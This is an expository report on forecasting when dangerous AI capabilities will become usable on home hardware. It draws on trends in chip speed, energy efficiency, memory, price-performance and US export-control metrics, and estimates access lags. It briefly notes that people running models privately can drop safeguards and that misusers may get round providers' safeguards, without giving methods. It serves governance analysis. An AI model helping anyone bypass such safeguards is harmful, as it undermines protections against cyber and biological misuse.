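# Forecasting the spread of dangerous AI capabilities from trends in compute density and energy use

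## What is being forecast, and in which units

Companies build the most capable AI models in data centres, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and mostly run them there too. Some of these models' capabilities are dangerous in the wrong hands, and the need for so much equipment currently limits who can use them unsupervised. That limit weakens every year because chips get faster and use less electricity per calculation, and developers learn to get equally good models from fewer calculations. A forecaster has to estimate when someone without a data centre will be able to use a capability that now needs one.

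The forecast is a range of dates, extrapolated from measured growth rates. Two of these rates concern hardware: how much computing fits into a chip or a budget, and how much power that computing draws. Extrapolating them is fairly easy, and most problems come from using one word for several quantities or giving a date without saying what is supposed to happen on it.

### Operations, watts and doubling times

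*Compute* is the arithmetic that goes into making or running an AI model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that people also use the word for the chips themselves and for the chips' speed. For forecasting, the amount of arithmetic is the useful sense, and its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (a single addition or multiplication). Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, does 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

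Electricity use is also measured as both an amount, in joules, and a rate, in watts. One watt is one joule per second. A machine that draws too many watts can trip a circuit breaker even if it uses too few joules to add much to the electricity bill. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the draw of a single AI chip at full load at around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. At that rate, the chip uses 3.6 million joules, or one kilowatt-hour, every hour.

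Researchers report growth either as an annual factor or as a doubling time. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the annual factor. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Using natural logarithms, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months, which is also the figure Epoch gives.

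It is always worth checking that a published growth rate and doubling time agree. Epoch's chip overview states in one sentence that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year and that their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. But growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.06 years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. Over a decade, the faster rate gives a 29-fold improvement and the slower one a 13-fold improvement, so a forecaster who uses the wrong figure will be off by a factor of more than two from this error alone.

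### Speed equals power times efficiency

Divide a chip's speed by the watts it draws and the result is its energy efficiency, in FLOP/s per watt. Since a watt is a joule per second, the seconds cancel, and the same number is also the operations the chip does per joule. Turned round, this gives the identity that joins the two hardware trends:

computing speed (FLOP/s) = power (watts) × energy efficiency (FLOP per joule)

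Computing speed, in operations per second, equals power in watts multiplied by operations per joule. This holds by definition, so no data could refute it, but it narrows down where growth can come from. Dividing both sides by chip area, or by the number of chips or racks, gives compute density, meaning speed per unit of whatever is scarce. Density can rise only if each unit draws more power or each joule does more operations.

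A data-centre operator can use both routes, with heavier cabling and liquid cooling to support more power. In a home, power soon reaches a limit. An ordinary North American household circuit, 15 amperes at 120 volts, carries at most 1,800 watts, and nobody expects that limit to double every few years. A laptop or a single graphics card leaves some of the 1,800 watts unused, so using the circuit's full capacity offers a one-off gain. After that, a home machine's speed can grow only as fast as its efficiency.

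According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025; HPC is high-performance computing), the best efficiency among ranked supercomputers rose from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023. At those efficiencies, 1,800 watts would yield 8 trillion FLOP/s in 2013 and 118 trillion in 2023. These numbers are far below those on an AI chip's data sheet, partly because supercomputer rankings count operations on 64-bit numbers, while AI chips now work with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, by Epoch's rule of thumb, so comparisons of FLOP/s make sense only at equal precision.

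FLOP/s per watt and FLOP per joule are the same unit, but per-watt and per-joule measures differ when the numerator isn't a rate. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested small language models on hardware ranging from Apple desktops to data-centre chips and divided the share of correct answers by the power drawn. Between 2023 and 2025, accuracy per watt improved 5.3 times, while accuracy per joule improved 18 times. The gain per joule was larger because newer hardware finishes each answer sooner, which saves energy without lowering the power draw at any moment. Power draw determines whether a model can run on a household circuit, while energy use determines what a month of running it costs.

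### From mainframes to personal computers

Computing has moved out of special buildings and into homes once before, and that move is unusually well documented. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) combines performance figures for computers going back to ENIAC, announced in 1946, with measurements of each machine's power draw at full load. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend now known as Koomey's law. Those forty doublings improved efficiency about a trillion times. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube era, faster still during the changeover to transistors, then more slowly in machines built from separate transistors, before microprocessors arrived.

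For personal computers alone, from 1975 to 2009, efficiency doubled every 1.52 years and speed per machine every 1.50 years. Over those 34 years, the fitted trends give an increase of about 6.7 million times in speed and 5.4 million times in efficiency. Since speed equals efficiency times power, the power of a personal computer can have grown by only about a quarter, and nearly all of the gain in speed came from more operations per joule. Meanwhile, the number of personal computers in use grew from 2.1 million in 1980 to about 1.2 billion in 2008.

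Saad-Falcon and colleagues draw a lesson from this history that applies to forecasting. Work moved to personal computers once they were efficient enough to meet users' needs within the power budget of a personal device, even though mainframes were still more powerful. Someone who wanted to type letters and keep accounts only needed a machine that could handle those tasks. A dangerous capability is a requirement of the same kind, so the relevant comparison is between the home machine and the task. The *frontier*, meaning the most capable models of the day, can advance without changing the date when a home machine meets that requirement.

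That explanation of why the move happened is partly right. Koomey and colleagues explain that shrinking a transistor made it cheaper and faster while also reducing its power use, so the effects of price and power use can't be separated in the historical series. The battery was plainly the constraint for laptops and phones, which their paper is mostly about. But a 1985 desktop computer could easily run from a wall socket, and its price probably held back more buyers than its power draw did. A forecaster should therefore track price-performance (speed per dollar of hardware) alongside energy efficiency, and base the forecast on whichever constraint will take longest to overcome.

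The 2011 paper predicted that the power needed for a fixed amount of computation would halve every year and a half. At that historical rate, a model that needs 30 kilowatts of chips to run would take about six years, or four halvings, to come under 1,800 watts.

That rate no longer holds. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reports that when he re-analysed the 2011 data, efficiency at peak output had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors draw proportionately less power, so that a chip of a given size needs no more electricity however many transistors it holds. Data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 match the slower rate almost exactly, and the supercomputer figures above give about the same rate. At 2.6 years per halving, it takes ten and a half years instead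 of six before the 30-kilowatt model can run on the household circuit. Better software shortens the wait, often by more than better hardware does, so a date based on hardware trends alone will be badly wrong.

### Why running a model is so much easier than training it

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. Each number, called a *parameter* or *weight*, sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. During training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. The weights of the top openly available models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments will remain able to restrain AI. Running the finished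 model is called *inference*. During inference, the weights don't change, and the model produces its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

Two approximations give the cost of each activity. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* uses them as its starting point:

training compute = 6 × N × D

inference compute per token = 2 × N

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters (N) on 10 trillion tokens (D). Training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip running at a steady 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need 190 years, and 10,000 such chips would need about a week if none sat idle. Producing one token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the same chip could do the arithmetic for a thousand-token answer in a fifth of a second. Real chips are slower because they spend much of the time fetching weights from memory. The training run uses as much compute as generating 30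 trillion tokens.

By these formulas, if developers increase the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, N, training compute grows with the square of N, while inference compute grows only in proportion to N. Epoch finds roughly this pattern in published language models, where the compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the training compute, with a lot of scatter. A training run that uses a hundred times as much compute therefore produces a model that needs only about ten times as much compute to run.

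Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work), after which a single cluster of only a few GPUs can run it. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives figures of tens of thousands of GPUs for training and "a few dozen" for each running copy. Running a model is thousands of times easier than training it, but still too hard for most private equipment. The difference between a few GPUs and a few dozen hardly matters to a government deciding what to monitor, since both are hard to find, but it matters more for a forecast about homes. Four data-centre chips draw about 4 kilowatts and three dozen draw 36, so on either estimate a full frontier model does not yet run on a household circuit.

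Developers can use more compute in training to get a model that needs less compute to run at the same performance. Epoch estimates that they can cut inference compute by at least a factor of ten if they use ten to a hundred times more training compute. They can train a smaller model on more data than would otherwise be economical, or prune a large one by deleting the weights that contribute least. A company with millions of customers has a strong commercial reason to do this, and if it publishes the resulting model, people with small machines benefit too.

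A model trained with less compute can also make up some of the difference by reasoning at greater length, or by producing many attempts and keeping the best. Epoch estimates that for most language tasks, using ten to a hundred times more compute per answer substitutes for about a factor of ten in training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a more recent example from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The larger of two models needed 111,300 tokens to reach a score of 0.70, while the other, with a tenth of the training compute, needed 1.6 million, about fourteen times as many.

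This narrows the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it, which puts home users at a disadvantage. If the best performance depends on a great deal of inference, each copy of a model takes more compute to run, as GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out. A model can fit on a private machine and still need weeks for a job that a data centre finishes in an hour, though for some jobs an attacker can wait. Epoch expects inference to replace the most training compute in tasks where answers are easy to check, such as writing a program that has to pass automatic tests, and estimates that five or six orders of magnitude of extra inference can replace three or four of training in such tasks. Some kinds of software exploitation seem to fit this description, since an attacker can test an attack on a private copy of the program.

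### Specifying the event

To be a forecast, the claim "Dangerous AI will run on a laptop by 2029" would have to specify the capability, the evidence for it, what the person using the laptop is doing, and arguably the type of laptop.

One 2026 forecast has most of what a usable forecast needs. In a talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, will offer capability in the class of GLM 5.2, a large *open-weight* model (one whose weights anyone can download), in roughly 18 months, which he places in late 2027. Osman specifies the device and the date, and he makes clear that the capability will come from a newer, more compact model, since nobody will fit the present weights of GLM 5.2 onto that card. Running the same weights on smaller hardware and matching their capability there have very different dates, because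 the first depends on improvements in hardware or compression, while the second also benefits from better training methods.

The prediction doesn't specify a test. "GLM 5.2-class" could mean equal marks on a science exam or equal skill at repairing a large codebase, and a small model can manage the exam long before the codebase. For a dangerous capability, the test should come from the field in which the danger arises. Epoch AI, for instance, maintains a cyber index, and in October 2026 it found that the best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. A forecaster can choose a score on such an index and predict when a model running on a gaming card will reach it.

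A forecast can depend on which test is used to measure capability. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues picked the best of their small models for each query, those models handled 97.8% of everyday chat requests but 77.0% of specialist graduate-level questions, and the best single model averaged 71.4% across the four sets of queries. These were mostly single questions with single answers. An intrusion into a company network is a long chain of steps in which early errors spoil later ones, so high scores on isolated questions are weak evidence that a model can carry one out. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" of this kind, in which test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Epoch AI adds that small open models are more likely to have been trained with particular benchmarks in mind. Models that run on private hardware therefore tend to reach a given test score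 before they have the capability it is meant to represent.

A forecast should also specify whether the actor trains a model, adapts one or runs one unchanged. Training a model from scratch requires a large cluster. Adapting an existing one, usually called *fine-tuning*, means continuing its training on a small, specialised dataset. This takes far less compute than the original training, though often a lot of human work. Running a model unchanged takes the least compute. Studies of diffusion, the growth in the number of actors who can use a capability, differ in which of these activities they count. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an "access effect", in which falling costs let more actors *train* a model of a given performance. The number of people who can *run* such a model grows much sooner if someone who has trained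 one releases the weights.

The last item, the equipment, comes in fairly distinct tiers. In the table below, the power figures for the small server and the large cluster assume 1,000 watts per chip, and those for the laptop and the gaming card are rough typical values.

| Tier | Typical equipment | Power | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | High-end machine with up to 128 GB of memory | Around 100 W | Runs small models, and mid-sized ones in compressed form |
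| One gaming card | RTX 5090, 32 GB, under $2,500 | Several hundred watts | Runs models of around 30 billion parameters in compressed form |
| Household circuit | Two or three gaming cards in one case | Up to 1,800 W | Runs larger compressed models; fine-tunes small ones |
| Small server | A few to a few dozen data-centre chips | 4 to 40 kW | Runs the largest models |
| Rented cloud | Any number of data-centre chips, by the hour | None at home | Whatever the customer can pay for and the provider allows |
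| Large cluster | 10,000 to 100,000 chips or more | 10 to 100 MW | Trains frontier models |

The first three rows are *private hardware*, meaning equipment that an individual can buy, cool with air and plug into a household circuit. They differ more in memory than in speed. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, fits into the 128 gigabytes of memory in a top Apple M4 Max machine when each weight is stored in 4 bits. A one-terabyte model would fill the memory of about thirty gaming cards. At the far end, 10,000 H100 chips at their launch price of $34,000 each cost $340 million, excluding the building.

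The cloud row is awkward because a person with no data centre can rent a few dozen chips this afternoon. Under a loose wording, the event has therefore already happened for every capability that open-weight models have. But renters lack privacy, because the provider has a payment record and can cut them off. Most of the concern about diffusion is over use that no company can see or stop, so a forecast of such use should cover only *owned* hardware. The quantity to estimate is then the *access lag*, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its arrival on private hardware. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lag for a single gaming card at 6 to 12 months on general benchmarks, and thought the lag in real use might be somewhat longer.

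### What hardware does not supply

Even if the forecast comes true and a gaming card can run a model with the dangerous capability, several other conditions must hold before anyone comes to harm.

Running a model at home requires its weights as well as fast enough hardware. If every developer that reaches a capability keeps its weights closed, and no one steals them, the date on which home hardware becomes fast enough does not matter. Most of the leading companies keep their weights closed and let customers use the models only through a website or a programming interface, where the company can refuse requests and watch for abuse. When a model runs on a private machine, its owner decides which safeguards to keep. An actor who gets around a company's safeguards, however, can use a frontier model on the company's own chips and needs no special hardware. Bengio and colleagues report that several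 companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Misuse also requires skill and materials, which differ widely between fields. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs biological material, laboratory equipment and practical technique. A model can help with planning and troubleshooting but cannot do the laboratory work. A cyberattacker needs a computer and a connection, so hardware access comes closest to being sufficient in that field, which is one reason to watch the cyber indices first. Some capabilities are dangerous only at scale, such as flooding a country with persuasive messages. The first card that can run a large model does not make these possible, because a home machine runs one copy or a handful, while a data centre runs thousands.

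Finally, the target has to be vulnerable. By the time a capability reaches private hardware, large organisations have had it for the length of the access lag, and they will usually have something better. Pilz and colleagues call this the "performance effect", in which the same fall in costs that lets small actors catch up with old capabilities lets big investors reach new ones. A software company with a stronger model than its attackers can find and repair flaws before a home model finds them. But it may not do so within six or twelve months, and its customers may not install the repairs. A patch gives little protection to a hospital running ten-year-old software, and a year's head start may not be enough to develop, test and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen.

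## Measuring growth in computing per chip, per area and per dollar

Published doubling times for AI chips range from 0.8 years to about four years, although the studies cover many of the same chips. The studies differ in what they count (operations, memory or dollars), which chips they sample, and how they treat the number formats and special circuits that chipmakers have added since 2016. Before using a doubling time, a forecaster needs to know which quantity doubled and whether a shortage of that quantity keeps a capability off private machines.

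### What to count and what to divide it by

The oldest density measure is transistors per square millimetre of silicon, which doubles about every two years according to the usual form of Moore's law. It tracks progress in manufacturing, so it is useful for judging whether chips can keep improving at all. It is a weak guide to speed, because designers choose how to use the transistors and some go unused. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the example of the GH100, the silicon inside Nvidia's H100. The full design has 18,432 basic arithmetic units, but the cards on sale have either 16,896 or 14,592 working units. The spare units let Nvidia sell chips with manufacturing defects.

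Most trend studies use speed per chip, in FLOP/s, which is the figure on the data sheet. It suits a forecast about someone with room for a single card. But it can rise without any gain in density if the manufacturer puts more silicon into the package. Nvidia's chips had long been close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and with its Blackwell generation of 2024 the company began joining two dies (separate pieces of silicon) into what software treats as one GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues count such a pair as one chip. Speed per unit of die area corrects for this and better measures how much arithmetic engineers can fit into a given piece of silicon.

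Speed per dollar matters to most buyers because their budgets are fixed. Memory per device, measured in gigabytes, determines whether a model's weights fit on the card. If they don't fit, the card has to keep fetching them from slower storage and is idle most of the time. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can fetch from its memory each second.

### One chip under the export rules

US export officials needed a speed measure that would hold across number formats, and they settled on Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

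TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bits per number)

The 2 reflects the two operations in a multiply-accumulate, a multiplication followed by an addition. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the width of the numbers in bits, so an 8-bit operation counts for half as much as a 16-bit one. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest result among them.

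Nvidia's B300, from 2025, peaks at 2,250 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 4,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. The 16-bit and 8-bit speeds both give a TPP of 36,000, because halving the width doubles the speed. The 4-bit speed gives 56,000, because Nvidia made 4-bit operations more than twice as fast as 8-bit ones. The chip's TPP is the higher figure, 56,000.

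*Performance density* is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced older criteria with two tiers, paragraphs a and b. Del Sozzo and colleagues summarise the limits in force in 2025. The stricter tier covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The second tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Without the density limits, a designer could split one fast chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and the customer could wire them together.

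The H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, shows how the limits work together. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 has 23.6 times the H20's TPP, which puts the H20 at about 2,370, just under the 2,400 limit. Nvidia could still export it under those rules, so its performance density must have been below 3.2 and its die larger than 2,370 / 3.2, or about 740 square millimetres. The H20 is therefore a very large chip that does little arithmetic for its size, and a forecaster who judged it only by its die area would greatly overestimate its performance.

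TPP leaves out memory. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) makes licence reviews more lenient for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The B300, with a bandwidth of 7,700 gigabytes per second, exceeds both limits.

### Fitting a line to the specifications

Estimating a trend from data sheets takes a list of chips, their release dates and one regression. Del Sozzo and colleagues assume exponential growth,

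Y = α × e^(βt)

where Y is the specification, t is the release year, and α and β are constants to be estimated. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln Y = ln α + βt, which is a straight line, and ordinary least squares finds the slope β that fits the points best. The annual growth rate is then e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β.

The regression through 18 of the best chips over 18 years shows performance growing by 69% a year, or doubling every 1.32 years. Comparing only the first and last chips gives a lower estimate. The Tesla C870 of 2007 performed 0.35 trillion operations per second and the B300 performs 2,250 trillion at 16 bits, an increase by a factor of about 6,400. That is 63% a year, or a doubling every 1.42 years. This estimate ignores the chips in between, and the last chip is little faster at 16 bits than the one before it.

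Each chip model counts once in such a regression, whether Nvidia sold a thousand units or a million. Across the whole sample, the fitted line accounts for 91% of the variation in (the logarithm of) 16-bit speed but only 54% of the variation in launch price. Even a close fit describes only the past, and a confidence interval around β doesn't account for the possibility that the trend will change.

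### Speed has outrun memory

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the Tesla design of 2006 to the Blackwell Ultra of 2025. They fitted one set of trends to all 102 GPUs and another to only the best performer from each year. They had launch prices for only 68 and did not adjust them for inflation.

| Specification | All GPUs: growth per year | All GPUs: doubling time | Yearly best: growth per year | Yearly best: doubling time |
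|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 68.7% | 1.32 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 1.67 years | 57.8% | 1.52 years |
| 64-bit speed, chips with many 64-bit units | 40.1% | 2.05 years | 41.2% | 2.0 years |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 years | 29.8% | 2.66 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years | 29.6% | 2.68 years |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.03 years | 22.7% | 3.39 years |

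The best chips improved faster than the rest, but their prices also rose faster. Across all GPUs, 16-bit speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year, doubling every two years. For the best GPUs of each year, it grew two or three percentage points more slowly, so buyers who want cheap computing have no reason to keep up with the top chips.

Although the sample includes only one manufacturer, it doesn't seem to leave out a much faster rival. In 2017, Nvidia's best chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16 bits. By 2025, AMD's best was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's and had slightly more memory (288 gigabytes compared with 270).

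The widening gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth matters more for this forecast. The C870 could do about 4.6 operations for every byte it fetched from memory, and the B300 can do about 292. Each token takes two operations per weight, and a 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so a chip serving a single user needs only about one operation per byte and nearly all of the B300's computing capacity would go unused. A data centre avoids this waste by serving many users at once, since it can use each weight it fetches for all of them. A person running one conversation at home can't do that, so the 23% growth in bandwidth reflects the improvement they would see better than the 62% growth in speed does.

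Memory has also become cheaper only slowly. Across the whole sample, gigabytes per dollar grew 9.0% a year, doubling in about eight years, and bandwidth per dollar grew 7.8% a year, doubling in about nine. For the best chips of each year, both grew less than 6% a year. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips close to the processor, is the main reason bandwidth rose as fast as it did after 2016, but it is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of what manufacturers spend on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the processor dies' share stayed at 13 or 14%, so cheaper dies would reduce the total only slightly.

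Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, so the newest data-centre systems seem to have improved faster in these respects than in raw speed. Some of that improvement comes from linking many chips together, which does not help a home machine with one graphics card.

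### Why Epoch AI found 2.3 years

Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, put growth in 16-bit speed at 36% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found the same doubling time for 32-bit speed in 47 chips, with an interval of 2.1 to 2.6 years. At that rate, speed grows sixfold in six years, compared with 18-fold if it doubles every 1.43 years.

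Part of the difference comes from the sample. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* database now holds more than 180 chips. Epoch includes a chip if researchers have trained notable models on it or if the manufacturer clearly built it for machine learning. The chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and others, and include some gaming and workstation cards. In a regression, a chip that almost nobody uses has the same weight as the H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to this, and say their own sample is closer to the hardware that most firms using AI have had available.

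How the studies treat tensor cores probably makes a bigger difference. A tensor core is a circuit that multiplies small matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's time. Nvidia introduced it in 2017, and the first version did 64 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, while an ordinary core does one. Epoch tracked ordinary and tensor performance as separate series, while Del Sozzo and colleagues combined them into one, using the tensor figure for every chip that had one.

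Epoch AI's own chip table shows how much depends on this choice. The P100 of April 2016 had no tensor cores and ran at 2.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 16 bits. The H100 of September 2022 does 1.3 × 10¹⁴ with its ordinary cores and 9.9 × 10¹⁴ with its tensor cores. Comparing ordinary cores with ordinary cores gives a doubling time of 2.5 years. Taking the best figure for each chip gives 1.2 years. (The separation is not perfectly clean in the table, which lists the newer B200 at 2.2 × 10¹⁵ under both headings.)

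Del Sozzo and colleagues defend merging because the two kinds of circuit compete for the same space. Nvidia can remove 64-bit units, which AI hardly needs, and fill the area with tensor cores, as it did in the B300. This is a good argument about the past, because a company training a model in 2022 did get the higher speed. Epoch has since reached a similar figure, estimating in its November 2026 chip overview that machine-learning performance per chip has grown by a factor of roughly 1.6 a year since 2015.

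The merged series is a less convincing guide to the future, because Nvidia can introduce tensor cores only once. Excluding the switch to tensor cores gives a slower trend. In Epoch's table, 16-bit tensor speed rose 21-fold between the V100 of June 2017 and the B300 of August 2025, doubling every 1.9 years. But the B300 has two dies and the V100 has one, so speed per die rose only about tenfold, doubling every 2.4 years. The dies are probably similar in size, because both are close to the same lithography limit, so 2.4 years is also a fair estimate of the doubling time for speed per unit of area.

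Manufacturers can still add more dies to a package, though this raises cost and means more heat to remove, so speed per chip may keep growing faster than speed per area. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their rates will last and describe multi-die chips and lower precision as short-term gains. For projections that start in 2026, a doubling time of around two years for speed per chip seems safer than 1.43 years.

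### Gains from shorter numbers

The 0.8-year doubling time comes from a version of "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In a 2024 presentation, Nvidia compared the P100, at 19 trillion operations per second in 2016, with the B200, at 20,000 trillion in 2024, and announced a thousandfold gain in eight years, which is growth of 138% a year.

The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, the B200 does about 2,200 trillion operations per second, around 116 times as many as the P100. Most of the remaining factor of nine comes from using 4-bit numbers, which makes the chip roughly four times as fast. The rest comes mainly from *sparsity*.

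Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, which doubles their theoretical peak speed. To benefit, a developer has to force a model's weights into that pattern, and this doesn't work for every model. When Del Sozzo and colleagues include this feature, called sparsity, in their regression, growth in 16-bit speed rises from 62% to 73% a year and the doubling time falls from 1.43 to 1.27 years. But the doubling from sparsity happens only once. Because it appears partway through the series, it makes the whole fitted line steeper, and extending that line counts the same gain again every few years.

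Lower precision causes the same distortion on a larger scale. Epoch AI calculated in 2023 that chips were on average about 8 times as fast with 16-bit tensor arithmetic as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit integers. At a doubling time of 2.3 years, a factor of 13 equals eight and a half years of ordinary progress. Part of the speedup came from matrix circuits and better ways of moving data, which had been added to the same chips.

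Shorter number formats benefit anyone whose model works in them, and people who run models at home rely heavily on 4-bit weights. But little further gain is possible. Formats have already halved three times, from 32 bits to 4, and can halve only twice more before each number is a single bit, with models losing accuracy along the way. Epoch AI sees little or no room for common formats to shrink further. An optimistic projection can include one more halving, as a one-time gain separate from the growth rate.

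### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs commonly used in machine learning, but Epoch suspected that this was because research groups had moved towards better GPUs as their budgets grew. It recommended using an underlying doubling time of 2.5 years.

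The newer series, which Epoch published in 2026, gives a faster rate and uses a different method. For each quarter since the start of 2023, Epoch AI divides the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

With this weighting, each chip affects the average in proportion to what buyers spend on it. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.88 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.33 times as much. Buyers spent $1.6 billion on the TPU and $32 billion on the GB300, so the average for all chips was about 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. A regression on chip models would have given the two chips equal weight.

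The fitted trend in performance per dollar is growth of 49% a year after inflation, a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard still gave this figure in November 2026. Growth was far from smooth, however. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on H100s, then roughly doubled within a year as Blackwell chips took over the market. The series covers twelve quarters and only one change of chip generation, so the slope depends heavily on when that change falls. Between the first quarter and the last, performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, or about 40% a year, nine percentage points below the fitted rate.

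Several other features of the data affect the result:

- **Prices.** Nvidia publishes no list price for most of these chips, so Epoch estimates what buyers paid from reported deals and executives' statements. For Google's and Amazon's chips it uses the cost of procurement, which leaves out the profit margin that an outside customer would have to pay. Part of the TPU's apparent advantage over the GB300 is simply Nvidia's margin.
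- **Number formats.** TPP is meant to cancel out differences in precision, but doesn't entirely. Epoch puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, while its 16-bit figures for the two generations differ by a factor of only 120 to 130. The price series therefore counts some of the extra 4-bit speed as general progress.
- **Peak speed.** The specifications are theoretical maxima. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia calculates them at a boost clock that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats. In 2023, Epoch AI gave a range of 20 to 70% for the share of peak speed that training runs achieve. A constant shortfall would leave the growth rate unchanged, but if memory keeps falling behind, the shortfall will grow and useful speed will rise more slowly than peak speed.

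Epoch's November 2026 overview still describes performance per dollar as doubling roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and the regression by Del Sozzo and colleagues gives a doubling time of two years at 16 bits. A central estimate of about two years, with a range of 1.7 to 2.5, fits these results better than the 1.7-year figure alone. This estimate applies to companies that buy data-centre chips.

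### What a private buyer can get

Gaming cards are cheap for the arithmetic they do. The RTX 4090 (September 2022) launched at $1,599 and reaches 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit tensor arithmetic. That is a third of the speed of an H100, which cost about $30,000, so the gaming card is about six times as fast per dollar. It also has more than five times as much memory per dollar, with 24 gigabytes against the H100's 80. Private buyers would be ahead of data centres if only arithmetic and memory per dollar mattered.

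Gaming cards are behind because a large model needs a lot of memory in one place, or in several places joined by fast links. Four gaming cards together have 96 gigabytes of memory, but current cards exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection inside a PC. Epoch AI puts the fastest PCIe link of 2023 at 128 gigabytes per second, while H100s exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second.

Gaming cards have also improved more slowly than data-center chips. According to Epoch AI's table, 16-bit tensor speed tripled in the four years between the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 4090, doubling every 2.5 years. Between the V100 and the H100, both data-center chips, it doubled every 1.7 years. Memory on the top gaming card grew from 11 gigabytes in 2018 to 32 gigabytes on the RTX 5090 in early 2025, doubling every 4.1 years.

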